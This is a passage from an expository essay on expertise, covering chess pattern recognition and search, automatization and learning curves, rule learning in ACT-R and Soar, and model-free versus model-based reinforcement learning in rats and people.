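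Chase and Simon proposed that a chunk works as the "if" part of an if-then rule. When a player recognises the pattern, a suitable move or plan comes to mind. For example, an isolated pawn has no pawn of its own colour on either neighbouring file, so no pawn can drive away an enemy piece on the square directly in front of it. An experienced opponent who sees one may immediately think of putting a knight on that square.

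The theory also includes search. A player imagines making the move and sees the resulting position in what Chase and Simon called the mind's eye. The player may recognise patterns in that position too, and these bring further moves to mind. Recognition therefore determines which branches of the tree the player searches to see where they lead. In dual-process terms, recognition resembles Type 1 processing because it happens without deliberate effort. Keeping track of imagined positions needs working memory, so it is clearly Type 2.

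### Holding's objections and template theory

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that Chase and Simon had overstated the importance of recognition. In a 1985 book and a 1992 article, he argued that chess skill depends mainly on search, judging the resulting positions, and general knowledge that isn't tied to particular patterns of pieces.

Some of the objections concerned memory. If players keep a position only in short-term memory, an unrelated task straight afterwards should make them forget it, but in experiments such tasks had little effect on recall. The chunks also seemed too small to explain masters' overall understanding of a position. Holding thought that 50,000 chunks was far too many. If a chunk records the pieces' positions relative to each other but not which squares they occupy, the same chunk can be used for different parts of the board, and about 2,500 would be enough.

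Other objections concerned how players choose a move. Most of the chunks Chase and Simon found consisted of pawns, and Holding doubted that pawn patterns could suggest many moves. He also argued that recognising the position on the board can't explain how players analyse the positions that might follow. In a 1982 experiment, Holding and Reynolds briefly showed players random positions, then asked them to find the best move. Stronger players didn't remember the positions any better, but they searched for the best move more effectively.

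In *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, Gobet and Simon (1998) accept two of the objections: Chase and Simon had underestimated both the size of chunks and how quickly experts can store new information in long-term memory. Gobet and Simon had already revised the theory in 1996 to deal with both problems. In the revised version, *template theory*, a chunk develops into a larger structure called a template when a player meets it often. A template has a fixed core and *slots* for details that vary from one game to another.

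For example, a template for a common opening might include the usual positions of the pawns and the castled kings, with a slot for a bishop that could be on any of three squares. A player who recognises the template only has to note where the bishop is. Building a template takes a lot of practice, but filling a slot takes at most a few seconds. Because the template is in long-term memory, an interrupting task does little to disrupt the player's memory of the position. Templates are also linked to plans, typical moves and judgments about which side stands better.

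Gobet and Simon did find larger chunks when they repeated the recall experiment on a computer, which removed the limit imposed by players' hands. The largest chunks of masters and grandmasters contained up to 17 pieces on average. The estimate of 50,000 chunks also survived a direct test of whether chunks record the squares pieces occupy. People remembered a position less well after an experimenter had reflected it or moved groups of pieces across the board, changes that shouldn't affect recall if chunks didn't record squares.

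Gobet and Simon's reply about search is less conclusive. They point out that Chase and Simon had always described recognition as continuing throughout the search, so a test of memory for the starting position can't refute the theory. This is a fair account of what Chase and Simon wrote, but a position that starts with its pieces on random squares will usually still look strange a few moves later, and stronger players still searched it better. They may have found useful patterns along the way, or they may just have been better at searching. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations unless the theory predicts how many familiar patterns should appear.

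### Memory for random material

Gobet and Simon later predicted that masters would keep a small advantage even with random positions, although the original result had seemed to show that experts' advantage depends entirely on meaningful material. A few familiar patterns will occur by chance on a scrambled board, and someone who knows more patterns should notice more of them.

They based the prediction on CHREST, a computer model of chunking, and a review of 13 studies confirmed it. Critics replied that an ordinary scrambled position still has some structure, since it contains, for instance, only one white king and at most eight black pawns. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (Gobet, Lane and Lloyd-Kelly, 2015) describes a further test in which experimenters chose both the pieces and their squares at random. The model predicted that the advantage would shrink but not disappear, and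 the results agreed.

In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) looked for the same effect outside chess. They collected 45 studies in which people of different skill levels tried to remember scrambled material from their own field, such as shuffled musical notes or lines of a computer program in random order. Experts did better than novices in 49 of the 55 experiments. For the 28 samples with enough data, involving 903 people, the average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41. Some studies with weak results appeared to have gone unpublished, and correcting for this reduced the correlation to 0.29.

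| Field | Samples | Correlation between expertise and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 5 | 0.69 |
| Games | 11 | 0.42 |
| Programming | 6 | 0.36 |
| Sports | 3 | 0.30 (not statistically significant) |
| Other | 3 | 0.24 (not statistically significant) |

The figure for music is probably high because of the material used. One set of experiments used only five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave, so familiar sequences could easily occur by chance.

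These results count against theories that explain expert memory only by an overall grasp of the situation, because a scrambled position has no overall meaning to grasp. Chunking theory predicted the effect's direction and its modest size. The evidence is weaker outside games. Some programmers had up to ten minutes to study the material, which gives experts time to memorise it in other ways. None of these experiments measures how much chunks help people make decisions.

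### How much is recognition and how much is search?

Players in fast games have too little time to analyse many continuations, so if experts still play well, they must be relying heavily on recognition. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon applied this reasoning to Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, who had played several matches against whole national teams. Kasparov faced four to eight strong opponents at once, so he had much less time for each move than in a tournament.

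In these matches, Kasparov performed like a player rated about 100 points lower on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. A player with a 100-point advantage should score about 64% against the weaker player, counting a draw as half a win. Gobet and Simon called the 100-point loss slight and concluded that recognition was the more important process. In *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) doubt that Kasparov would have agreed, since the loss would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth.

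Bruce Burns's *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004) used a larger set of results, from three samples of tournaments in blitz chess, in which a player has five minutes for the whole game. Performance at blitz accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although they had less than 5% of the normal time.

Players who are good at slow chess are therefore mostly good at fast chess too. The 81% figure doesn't measure how much of chess skill is recognition, because players who practise a lot probably improve at both recognition and search, so a test of one will also predict the other. Blitz also leaves time for a little search, and some people may be better than others at searching quickly.

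Van Harreveld and colleagues compared games at different speeds on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted results less well as time limits became shorter. They concluded that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. The finding is compatible with Burns's correlation, since the stronger player can remain the favourite at blitz while losing more often than in a slow game.

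Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) measured the quality of moves in six years of an annual Monaco tournament, where leading grandmasters played each other once at rapid speed and once blindfold, without seeing the pieces. Chabris and Hearst compared these games with slow games between the same players, using a chess program to find blunders, which they defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's own choice. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic later checked the rapid and blindfold games with a stronger program in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (2010).

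| Type of game | Thinking time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves (Chabris and Hearst) | Blunders per 1,000 moves (Jeremic and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 3 minutes | 5.02 | not checked |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 | 7.21 |
| Blindfold | similar to rapid | 7.63 | 9.02 |

Chabris and Hearst took the difference between slow and rapid games as evidence that search is more important than Gobet and Simon had allowed. In his reply, *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet used the same figures to argue for recognition. The number of blunders rose by 36.5% in the rapid games, but the grandmasters had less than a sixth of the thinking time. Gobet argued that such a large cut would have done more harm if skill depended mainly on search. The share of moves that were blunders rose by only 0.18 percentage points. In games of about 49 moves,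 the average Jeremic and colleagues found for the rapid games, that is one extra blunder per player every eleven games.

Gobet's argument depends on the assumption that the harm should be roughly proportional to the number of positions a player no longer has time to examine. But a search tree grows very quickly with depth. If a player considers three plausible moves at every point, looking *d* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, leads to 3ᵈ final positions. With time for only a sixth as many, the player looks about 1.6 (log₃ 6) fewer moves ahead. A theory that gave search the main role could therefore also predict a fairly small increase in blunders.

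Even a precise measure of the loss wouldn't settle the question, because speed affects both recognition and search. If players recognise new patterns in every position they imagine, less time to search also means fewer chances to recognise patterns. Gobet accepts that chunking theory predicts worse play at higher speeds, so the disagreement is over how much worse. He concedes that nobody can call the observed loss large or small without numerical predictions or comparable figures for weaker players. The program also counted only large errors, while top players often lose by accumulating small ones.

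### Evidence from the moves players consider

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave chess players problems with a clear best move. They used a chess program to compare the move each player first preferred with the one the player chose after deliberating, rather than relying on differences in speed. Both experts and less skilled players improved significantly, on easy problems as well as hard ones. This is good evidence that experts can improve on their first ideas, though the problems were of a kind that rewards careful calculation.

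Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler game, in which each player tries to get four pieces in a row. They estimated how far ahead people planned by fitting a computer model of search to their moves. According to the summary in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2025), more expert players planned further ahead. People also planned further ahead when they had more time for each move, but they didn't play any better, possibly because they overlooked more along the way. Planning further ahead is therefore part of expertise in this game, but it isn't enough on its own. Unlike in chess, nobody comes to this game with decades of stored patterns.

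In chess, the benefit of thinking longer depends on the position. Kuperwajs and colleagues chose two positions that had come up thousands of times on the website Lichess. In one, a chess program's shallowest search picks the same move as a search 15 moves deep, counting both sides' moves. In the other, the deeper search finds a different move that raises the estimated chance of winning by about 0.15. More time led people to play better moves only in the second position. Weaker players improved the most there, while stronger players already chose quite good moves at the fastest speeds and improved a little with more time. Two positions are too few for a general conclusion, and the players chose their own time limits.

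Gobet has also built a computer model that combines the two processes. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) proposes that templates can make search easier, for example by letting a player search through types of position as well as individual moves. In a version with 150,000 chunks, meant to approximate a grandmaster, templates supply 62% of the moves the model considers during search, chunks 23%, and general rules of thumb 15%. These figures are a model's predictions of where candidate moves come from, not of how much a player gains by examining them.

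The two camps in the speed chess argument disagree less than it suggests, since both accept that grandmasters use recognition and search. The evidence suggests that recognition supplies a few promising moves and search corrects the choice among them. It doesn't support assigning a fixed percentage to each, because the value of search varies with the position, the player and the time available.

### Recognition outside chess

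In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders usually described considering only one option, fewer than the two the researchers had expected them to compare under time pressure. In what Klein called *recognition-primed decision making*, a commander recognises a situation as typical of a certain kind, and a plausible action comes to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out, does it if it seems likely to work, and otherwise changes it or moves on to the next idea.

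In a well-known case, firefighters sprayed water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire, but it didn't respond as expected, and the room was unusually hot and quiet. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. The lieutenant hadn't known this, but had recognised that the fire didn't fit any familiar pattern.

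Like chess players, commanders recognise a possible action and then test it in their imagination. But commanders look for an action that will work, while chess players often compare several moves to find the best. The evidence also differs, because Klein relied on people's memories of their own decisions. Such accounts may be unreliable, since participants in Wason and Evans's card experiments sincerely explained their choices in ways that probably missed the real causes. Interviews also can't show how often a commander's first idea was worse than an alternative that never came to mind.

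Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, and Klein had studied its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), they asked when people should trust an expert's intuition and agreed on two conditions. The first is a regular environment, in which cues the expert can notice have stable relationships with what happens next or with the results of possible actions. The second is enough opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

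A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Kahneman and Klein cite poker, where a skilled player may lose a hand but good decisions reliably improve the chances of winning. Chess meets both conditions easily. Firefighting meets them fairly well, since buildings burn in somewhat predictable ways and commanders soon see the results of their decisions. Long-range political forecasting and picking individual stocks barely meet the first condition, because publicly available cues predict little. More experience can't make those cues more predictive, though it may make the forecaster more confident.

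Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel sure of an answer when it came easily and nothing they noticed contradicted it. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking instead at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it. They also warn that a professional may have expertise in only some parts of a job. An auditor, for example, may judge ordinary accounts well but be much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

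Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue before predicting, and didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

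## How practice turns slow steps into fast ones

Chess masters take years to store their patterns, so researchers can't easily watch them do it. Psychologists have studied the same kind of change in simple tasks that people master in hours or weeks. They call it *automatization*, which means that a task takes less time and attention with practice. Computer scientists have also written programs that learn shortcuts from their own problem solving, and anyone can inspect what these programs have stored and how much computation the shortcuts take.

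### Automatic detection

In *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) asked people to memorise one to four letters or digits before each trial. Participants then watched a rapid series of 20 displays, each with up to four characters, and reported whether any of the memorised ones had appeared. Memorised characters that appeared were targets, and the other characters in the displays were distractors.

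The experimenters chose the characters in two ways. Under *consistent mapping*, a character that was a target on one trial was never a distractor on another, so a person might always look for digits among consonants. Under *varied mapping*, the same character could be a target on one trial and a distractor on another. A person might look for M, J, D and G on one trial, then for C, J, K and H on the next, with D now among the distractors.

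With varied mapping, people did much worse as the number of characters rose, as they would if they compared the characters one at a time. Shiffrin and Schneider called this *controlled search*. With consistent mapping, the number of characters made almost no difference, and even the hardest condition was easier than the easiest one with varied mapping. Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that a well-practised target attracts attention by itself, and called this *automatic detection*.

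To see how this ability develops, Shiffrin and Schneider trained four new participants to look for consonants from one half of the alphabet among consonants from the other half. Each display had two characters and lasted 200 milliseconds. Over the first 1,500 trials, participants went from detecting just over 50% of targets to about 90%, and false alarms fell from about 12% to 3%. Participants said that they rehearsed the memorised letters for roughly the first 600 trials and then gradually stopped. After 600 more trials with displays of only 120 milliseconds, they detected about 82% of targets. The researchers estimated that controlled search would have needed 600 to 800 milliseconds per display to do as well.

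The experimenters then swapped the two sets, so the old targets became distractors. Participants knew about the swap, but they detected fewer targets than they had as beginners. They needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time.

People with far more practice did no better. Four participants had done roughly 20,000 trials, always looking for digits among consonants or the reverse. All four predicted that swapping the targets and distractors would make no difference. After the swap, their estimated rate of detecting both targets on two-target trials fell from about 80% to about 20%, and it hardly recovered over the next 1,584 trials.

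Shiffrin and Schneider's explanation is that the old targets kept attracting attention when they were only distractors. This is a clear case of what Evans and Stanovich mean by an autonomous process, since the pull on attention ran against the person's intentions. Practice alone didn't produce this pull. In another experiment, people spent 24 sessions of about an hour on varied mapping. When the letters changed roles freely, they still did worse with four memorised letters than with two.

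### A race between calculation and memory

Shiffrin and Schneider showed when automatic detection develops, but many psychologists described the shift to automatic processing only as a gradual withdrawal of attention. Critics replied that this description explains little without saying what people learn. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that people accumulate memories of past answers.

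Children first add 3 and 4 by counting, which is slow but reliable. In Logan's *instance theory*, a child stores a separate memory of the problem and its answer each time they attend to it. Attending to the problem again also retrieves those memories. Counting and retrieval then race, and the child gives whichever answer arrives first. Answers can come faster even if counting does not speed up, because at least one memory is more likely to arrive early as memories accumulate, and eventually the child stops counting.

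The theory predicts a particular learning curve:

RT = a + bN^(−c)

RT is the response time, N is the number of times the person has practised the problem, and *a* is the fastest time practice can achieve. The time that practice can remove is *b*, and *c* sets how quickly practice removes it. This *power function* gives large gains early in practice and smaller ones later.

The race between memories produces this curve. Suppose the chance that one memory has still not arrived by time *t* is exp(−(t/s)^k), where *s* sets the typical retrieval time and *k* the shape of the distribution. The chance that none of N independent memories has arrived is this quantity raised to the power N, or exp(−N(t/s)^k). That is the original distribution with *s* replaced by sN^(−1/k), so the average time shrinks as a power of N, with c = 1/k. The spread of response times must shrink by the same factor. Logan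 says no other theory of skill predicted this.

Logan tested the theory on *alphabet arithmetic*, in which people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. Beginners count through the alphabet, and each extra step typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. Participants practised 80 equations, each 72 times, over 12 sessions. For true equations that added 2, Logan's best-fitting values were a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. For the tenth presentation, the formula gives a response time of 384 + 2,052 × 10^(−0.317), or 1,373 milliseconds.

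| Presentation | Predicted response time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| 1st | 2,436 |
| 2nd | 2,031 |
| 10th | 1,373 |
| 11th | 1,344 |
| 72nd | 913 |

The second presentation saves about 400 milliseconds, and the eleventh only about 30.

By the twelfth session, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, so participants had apparently stopped counting. Logan and Stuart Klapp then tested them on letters from the other half of the alphabet. Responses slowed sharply, and each step again took about 400 milliseconds. Participants had learned particular answers but had not become much better at counting through the alphabet.

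Another of Logan's experiments supports the idea of separate memories. Some people judged whether strings of letters were words every time they saw them, while others alternated between judging that and judging whether the strings could be pronounced. Those who alternated gained less speed from repetition, but their estimates of how often they had seen each string were at least as accurate. They had apparently stored the encounters, even though the memories did less to speed up their answers.

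Instance theory may also explain why automatic detection took thousands of trials while alphabet arithmetic took 72 trials per problem. Logan argues that automaticity depends on how many times a person encounters each item, and that arrays of letters may be hard to remember.

### The shape of the learning curve

Even in Logan's data, the power function fitted badly for equations that added 5, where responses began to speed up faster after about 24 presentations. Several participants said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. When Logan tried the task himself, he used his own name, Gordon Logan, to remember that G + 5 = L.

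The wider evidence for the power function also had a flaw. In 1981 Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom found that it fitted 15 sets of data better than an exponential function did, but they had averaged the participants' data. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted each person's data separately and found that most individual curves were closer to exponential. On an exponential curve, each trial removes a constant proportion of the time that practice can still save, whereas on a power curve that proportion shrinks with practice.

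Averaging can turn exponential curves into something like a power curve. Suppose two people start with the same excess time, and each trial removes half of one person's remaining excess and 5% of the other's. Their average excess falls by 27.5% on the first trial. After ten trials the fast learner has almost nothing left to gain, and the average falls by only about 5% per trial. The average makes learning appear to slow down, although each person still removes the same fraction of their remaining excess on every trial.

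Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Refining the Law of Practice*, re-analysed the 17 data sets from the 2000 study. (The first author is Nathan Evans, not the Jonathan Evans of dual-process theory.) They used a method that accounts for some curves being more flexible than others, and they added versions in which rapid learning starts only after a delay. An exponential form was the best model in 15 of the 17 sets, and a delayed form was the best in 13. The standard power function was never the best. All three researchers from the 2000 study took part, so this isn't an independent check, but it answers the objection that the exponential had done better only because it was more flexible.

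These results count against Logan's formula more than against the idea of a change from calculation to memory. We would expect a delay if people calculate for a while before they have memories they can use. In 1997 the psychologist Timothy Rickard found that people practising made-up arithmetic had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. The power function fit the data for each strategy but not the data as a whole. Like Logan, he found that learning was highly specific to the practised problems, but he concluded that the results didn't support instance theory.

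### Compiling two steps into one

ACT-R, a computer model of the mind that John Anderson and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, has a related mechanism called *production compilation*. The model stores facts separately from if-then rules, which are called productions. Only one rule can act at a time, and each normally takes 50 milliseconds.

Suppose the model has to add 3 and 4. One rule starts a memory retrieval for the sum, and once the model has retrieved 7, a second rule outputs it. If each rule takes 50 milliseconds and the retrieval takes 200, the whole process takes 300 milliseconds. Production compilation combines the two rules into one that includes the retrieved fact: "If the task is to add 3 and 4, output 7." The new rule needs no retrieval and takes 50 milliseconds, but it works only for 3 + 4.

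The new rule takes over gradually. ACT-R chooses between rules by their estimated usefulness, called utility, and a compiled rule normally starts at zero. Each time the model repeats the same two steps, the new rule's utility moves a fraction of the way toward that of the first of the two original rules. If that fraction is the usual 0.2 and the first original rule has a utility of 10, the new rule's utility reaches 2 after one repetition, 6.7 after five and 8.9 after ten. A combination that occurs once therefore has little effect on later behaviour.

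ACT-R can't combine two rules if the first looks at the screen and the second responds to what appears there. The new rule would have that observation built in, but the screen may show something else next time.

### From an impasse to a new rule

The computer architecture Soar learns from whole episodes of problem solving. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) presented *chunking*, the way Soar learns, as a general learning mechanism. Soar's developers call each learned rule a chunk, but unlike a chess player's chunk, it is a rule for acting.

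Soar learns when it reaches an *impasse*, a point where its rules don't determine what to do next. The example here is invented, but it follows the procedure in Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom's *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (1990).

1. Soar has to put block A on block B, but block C is on top of A. It can move C to the table or onto B, and no rule favours either move. This is the impasse.
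2. Soar creates a subgoal of choosing between the moves and tries each in imagination. With C on the table, it can finish by moving A. With C on B, it must move C again first. It also notices that C is the same colour as another block, D.
3. Soar concludes that the table is better. This result settles the original choice.
4. Soar traces the result back through the rules that produced it to facts that existed before the impasse. These are that A should go on B, that C is on A, that B is clear, and that both moves are available. The colours played no part in the result, so Soar leaves them out.
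5. Soar replaces the particular blocks with variables and stores a new rule: "If X should go on Y, Z is on X, Y is clear, and Z can go either to the table or onto Y, prefer the table."

The next time such a choice comes up, Soar applies the rule immediately and doesn't reach an impasse. The rule also works for blocks that Soar has never seen. Logan's participants showed no such benefit with new letters, although Logan accepted that general procedures may develop in other kinds of task.

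A rule learned this way may be too general. Suppose that during the subgoal Soar looks for a reason not to use the table, finds none, and concludes that it can use it. Soar then has no result to trace back for that step, so the new rule may omit a fact that mattered, such as that the table was dry. If it does, the rule will later lead Soar to prefer the table even when it is wet. Because the rule prevents the impasse, Soar won't go through the reasoning that might have revealed the mistake.

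### When stored rules slow a system down

A correct rule can also make a program slower. At each step, Soar checks all its rules against the current situation, and it can't use knowledge about the task to shorten the check. Kim and Rosenbloom, in *A Transformational Analysis of Expensive Chunks*, define the *utility problem* as a program taking longer to run after learning than before.

Tambe and colleagues measured the effect of chunking on eight tasks. In the table, a total speed-up below 1 means Soar spent more time checking rules after learning.

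| Task | Reduction in number of actions | Speed of each action (before learning = 1) | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.59 times | 0.89 | 10.27 |
| Water jug | 9.13 times | 0.57 | 5.22 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20 times | 0.83 | 5.16 |
| Farmer | 11.09 times | 0.45 | 5.04 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.53 times | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Grid | 13.54 times | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Two queens | 5.21 times | 0.06 | 0.32 |
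| Magic square | 6.59 times | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Learning reduced the number of actions in every task. But in the magic square task, each action took about 25 times as long, so the program became four times slower after learning only five rules. Tambe and colleagues knew of no other slowdown like this among the several dozen tasks that researchers had tried in Soar.

The grid task, in which Soar finds a path between two points, shows how one rule can take so much computation to check. Good advice about which way to turn may let Soar go almost straight to the destination. But the rule it learns leaves out that advice and amounts to "If a path of this length joins the two points, take it." To check whether the rule applies, Soar has to do the kind of search that learning was supposed to remove, and it has no way to guide that search. If every point has four neighbours, checking for a path of ten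 steps can produce up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, partial matches.

Tambe and colleagues' solution was to restrict how programmers describe a task to Soar. A point now has one neighbour to the north, one to the east, and so on, instead of several under the single label "connected to", so each condition in a rule has at most one match. The time needed to check a rule then rises only in proportion to its length. But a rule for going north and then east no longer covers going east and then north, so Soar may have to learn many narrow rules in place of one broad one.

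Steven Minton took a different approach in the 1980s with the planning program PRODIGY, which kept a learned rule only if its estimated benefit exceeded its cost:

utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average cost of checking

Suppose a rule saves two seconds whenever it applies, and checking whether it applies takes 0.03 seconds. If it applies on 5% of checks, it saves an average of 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07 seconds per check. If it applies on 1%, it loses 0.01 seconds per check. It breaks even at 1.5%. The difficulty of the original problem affects only the time saved when the rule applies, so even the solution to a hard problem isn't worth storing if the situation almost never comes up again.

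The same condition applies to people. Logan's participants saw 80 equations 72 times each. If they had seen 5,760 different equations once each, they would have had no past answers to retrieve. The correct response must also stay the same each time the situation repeats. The letter D appeared repeatedly under varied mapping, but it was sometimes a target and sometimes a distractor, so no stored response to it could be right every time.

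## Stored values and planning in reinforcement learning

A stored response is useful only while it remains the right one. *Reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, shows what happens when a stored response stops being right. In *model-free* control, the program chooses actions by their stored values, while in *model-based* control it plans using a model of what actions lead to. Many researchers connect this division with the one between System 1 and System 2. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, for example, associates System 1 with model-free algorithms and System 2 with model-based ones.

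### Two ways to value an action

Let Q(s,a) stand for the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, meaning the total reward the program can expect from then on. A model-free learner keeps a table of these values and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here *r* is the reward from the step, *s′* is the new situation, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest stored value among the actions available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α scales each correction. The part in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. Some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern much like this error, which helps explain the formula's influence in neuroscience (Collins and Cockburn, 2020, *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*).

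A model-based planner stores the probability P(s′|s,a) that an action leads to each new situation, along with the reward found there. It calculates values only when it needs them:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [r(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

The sum covers every situation the action might lead to. The planner finds the values on the right-hand side by applying the same formula to the next step, and repeats this until the end of the task. This calculation estimates the same quantity that the stored-value method looks up.

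Suppose a robot starts in a hallway, with room A on the left and room B on the right. Each room has two doors. One door in room A leads to a reward of 10, one in room B leads to a reward of 6, and the other two lead to nothing. The maze is short, so let γ be 1. After enough exploration, the robot's stored values are 10 for going left and 6 for going right.

Now someone removes the reward of 10 and tells the robot. A planner changes one entry in its model, calculates 0 for left and 6 for right, and goes right on the next trip. A model-free robot can't use the information, because its table contains only totals and no record of which reward each total came from. With α at 0.5, it wastes three trips:

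| Trip | Value of left before the trip | Value of right | Choice | Value of the empty door after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | Left | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | Left | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6 | Left | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Right | 1.25 |

The first wasted trip doesn't lower the value of going left, because the robot updates that value as it enters room A, when the stored value of the door is still 10. In a longer maze, the change would take more trips to reach the start.

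Using stored values takes almost no computation. A model-free robot only compares the stored values of its available actions, whereas a planner has to search a tree that grows as quickly with depth as a chess player's.

### Rats that keep pressing

In the early 1980s, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used a similar test, called *outcome devaluation*, on rats. A hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for instance by pairing them with illness. Finally, they let the rat press the lever again but deliver no pellets, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing now brings something it dislikes.

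After the devaluation, moderately trained rats press much less, while extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call the first behaviour *goal-directed* and the second *habitual*. The overtrained rat behaves like the model-free robot on its first trip after the change.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, point out that extensive training doesn't always make behavior insensitive to devaluation. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods remain sensitive however long they train. Entering the food tray, the action closest to the reward, also seems to remain sensitive, though the evidence is weaker.

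Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but don't form the habit. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex keep pressing for devalued food even after only moderate training. This is good evidence that the two kinds of control depend on partly different brain regions.

The test is weaker evidence about what an individual rat has stored. Collins and Cockburn note that a planner could also fail it by using the wrong model, not updating its goal or making an error in its plan. *Hierarchical Action Control* adds that the insensitivity appears only while experimenters withhold the food. Habits are also hard to produce in people in the laboratory, according to *Bad habits–good goals?*, a review of habit and alcoholism.

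### Using the more certain estimate

If a brain has both kinds of control, it needs a way to choose between them when they disagree. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that it uses whichever one gives the less uncertain estimate of the action's value. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds. An animal that knows a lever has exactly a 50% chance of giving a reward isn't uncertain in this sense, even though the result of each press depends on luck.

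The two methods are uncertain for different reasons. A planner uses experience efficiently, because one new observation immediately affects every value it calculates. But real planners have to take shortcuts, such as ignoring some branches, and the theory treats the resulting errors as noise that grows with each step of search. Stored values have almost no such noise, but they need more experience to become accurate, as in the maze. Neither kind of uncertainty falls to zero, because the world may change and old experience gradually becomes irrelevant.

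Some invented variances (a measure of how spread out the plausible values are) show how this could produce the rats' behaviour:

| Action and training | Planner: limited experience + search noise | Stored value | Less uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early in training | 0.020 + 0.004 = 0.024 | 0.040 | Planner |
| Lever, after long training | 0.003 + 0.004 = 0.007 | 0.006 | Stored value |
| Food tray, after long training | 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.004 | 0.005 | Planner |
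| Lever, long training, two actions and two foods | 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.010 | 0.013 | Planner |

Evaluating a visit to the food tray takes fewer steps of search than evaluating a lever press. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which reduces the accuracy of stored values more than that of search.

In simulations, Daw and colleagues reproduced the general pattern of all four results without trying to match the rats' exact rates of pressing. The search noise is essential because without it, the planner's estimates would always be at least as certain as the stored values, and the simulated rat would never form a habit.

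Both controllers pursue the same rewards, and a stored value is sometimes the better estimate, so this theory doesn't treat habit as an irrational impulse that interferes with reason. The basic version doesn't save effort, though, because both controllers calculate their values before the animal compares their uncertainties. Daw and colleagues suggest that the animal could instead make this comparison at each step of the search and stop when more search wasn't worth the effort.

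### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) looked for both kinds of control in people, using what researchers now call the *two-step task*. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. Each trial began with a choice between two symbols. A symbol led to its usual second screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's usual screen 30% of the time. On the second screen, participants chose between two more options. Each option's chance of paying money drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning.

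Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free learning from planning. Suppose symbol 1 leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, with the odds reversed for symbol 2. A participant chooses symbol 1, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner credits symbol 1 with the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A planner raises its estimate for blue and becomes more likely to choose symbol 2, which usually leads there. If the best option on blue now seems to win 70% of the time and the best on pink 50%, symbol 1 is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56, and symbol 2 is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64.

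| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Rare screen, won | More likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Usual screen, didn't win | Less likely to repeat | Less likely to repeat |
| Rare screen, didn't win | Less likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |

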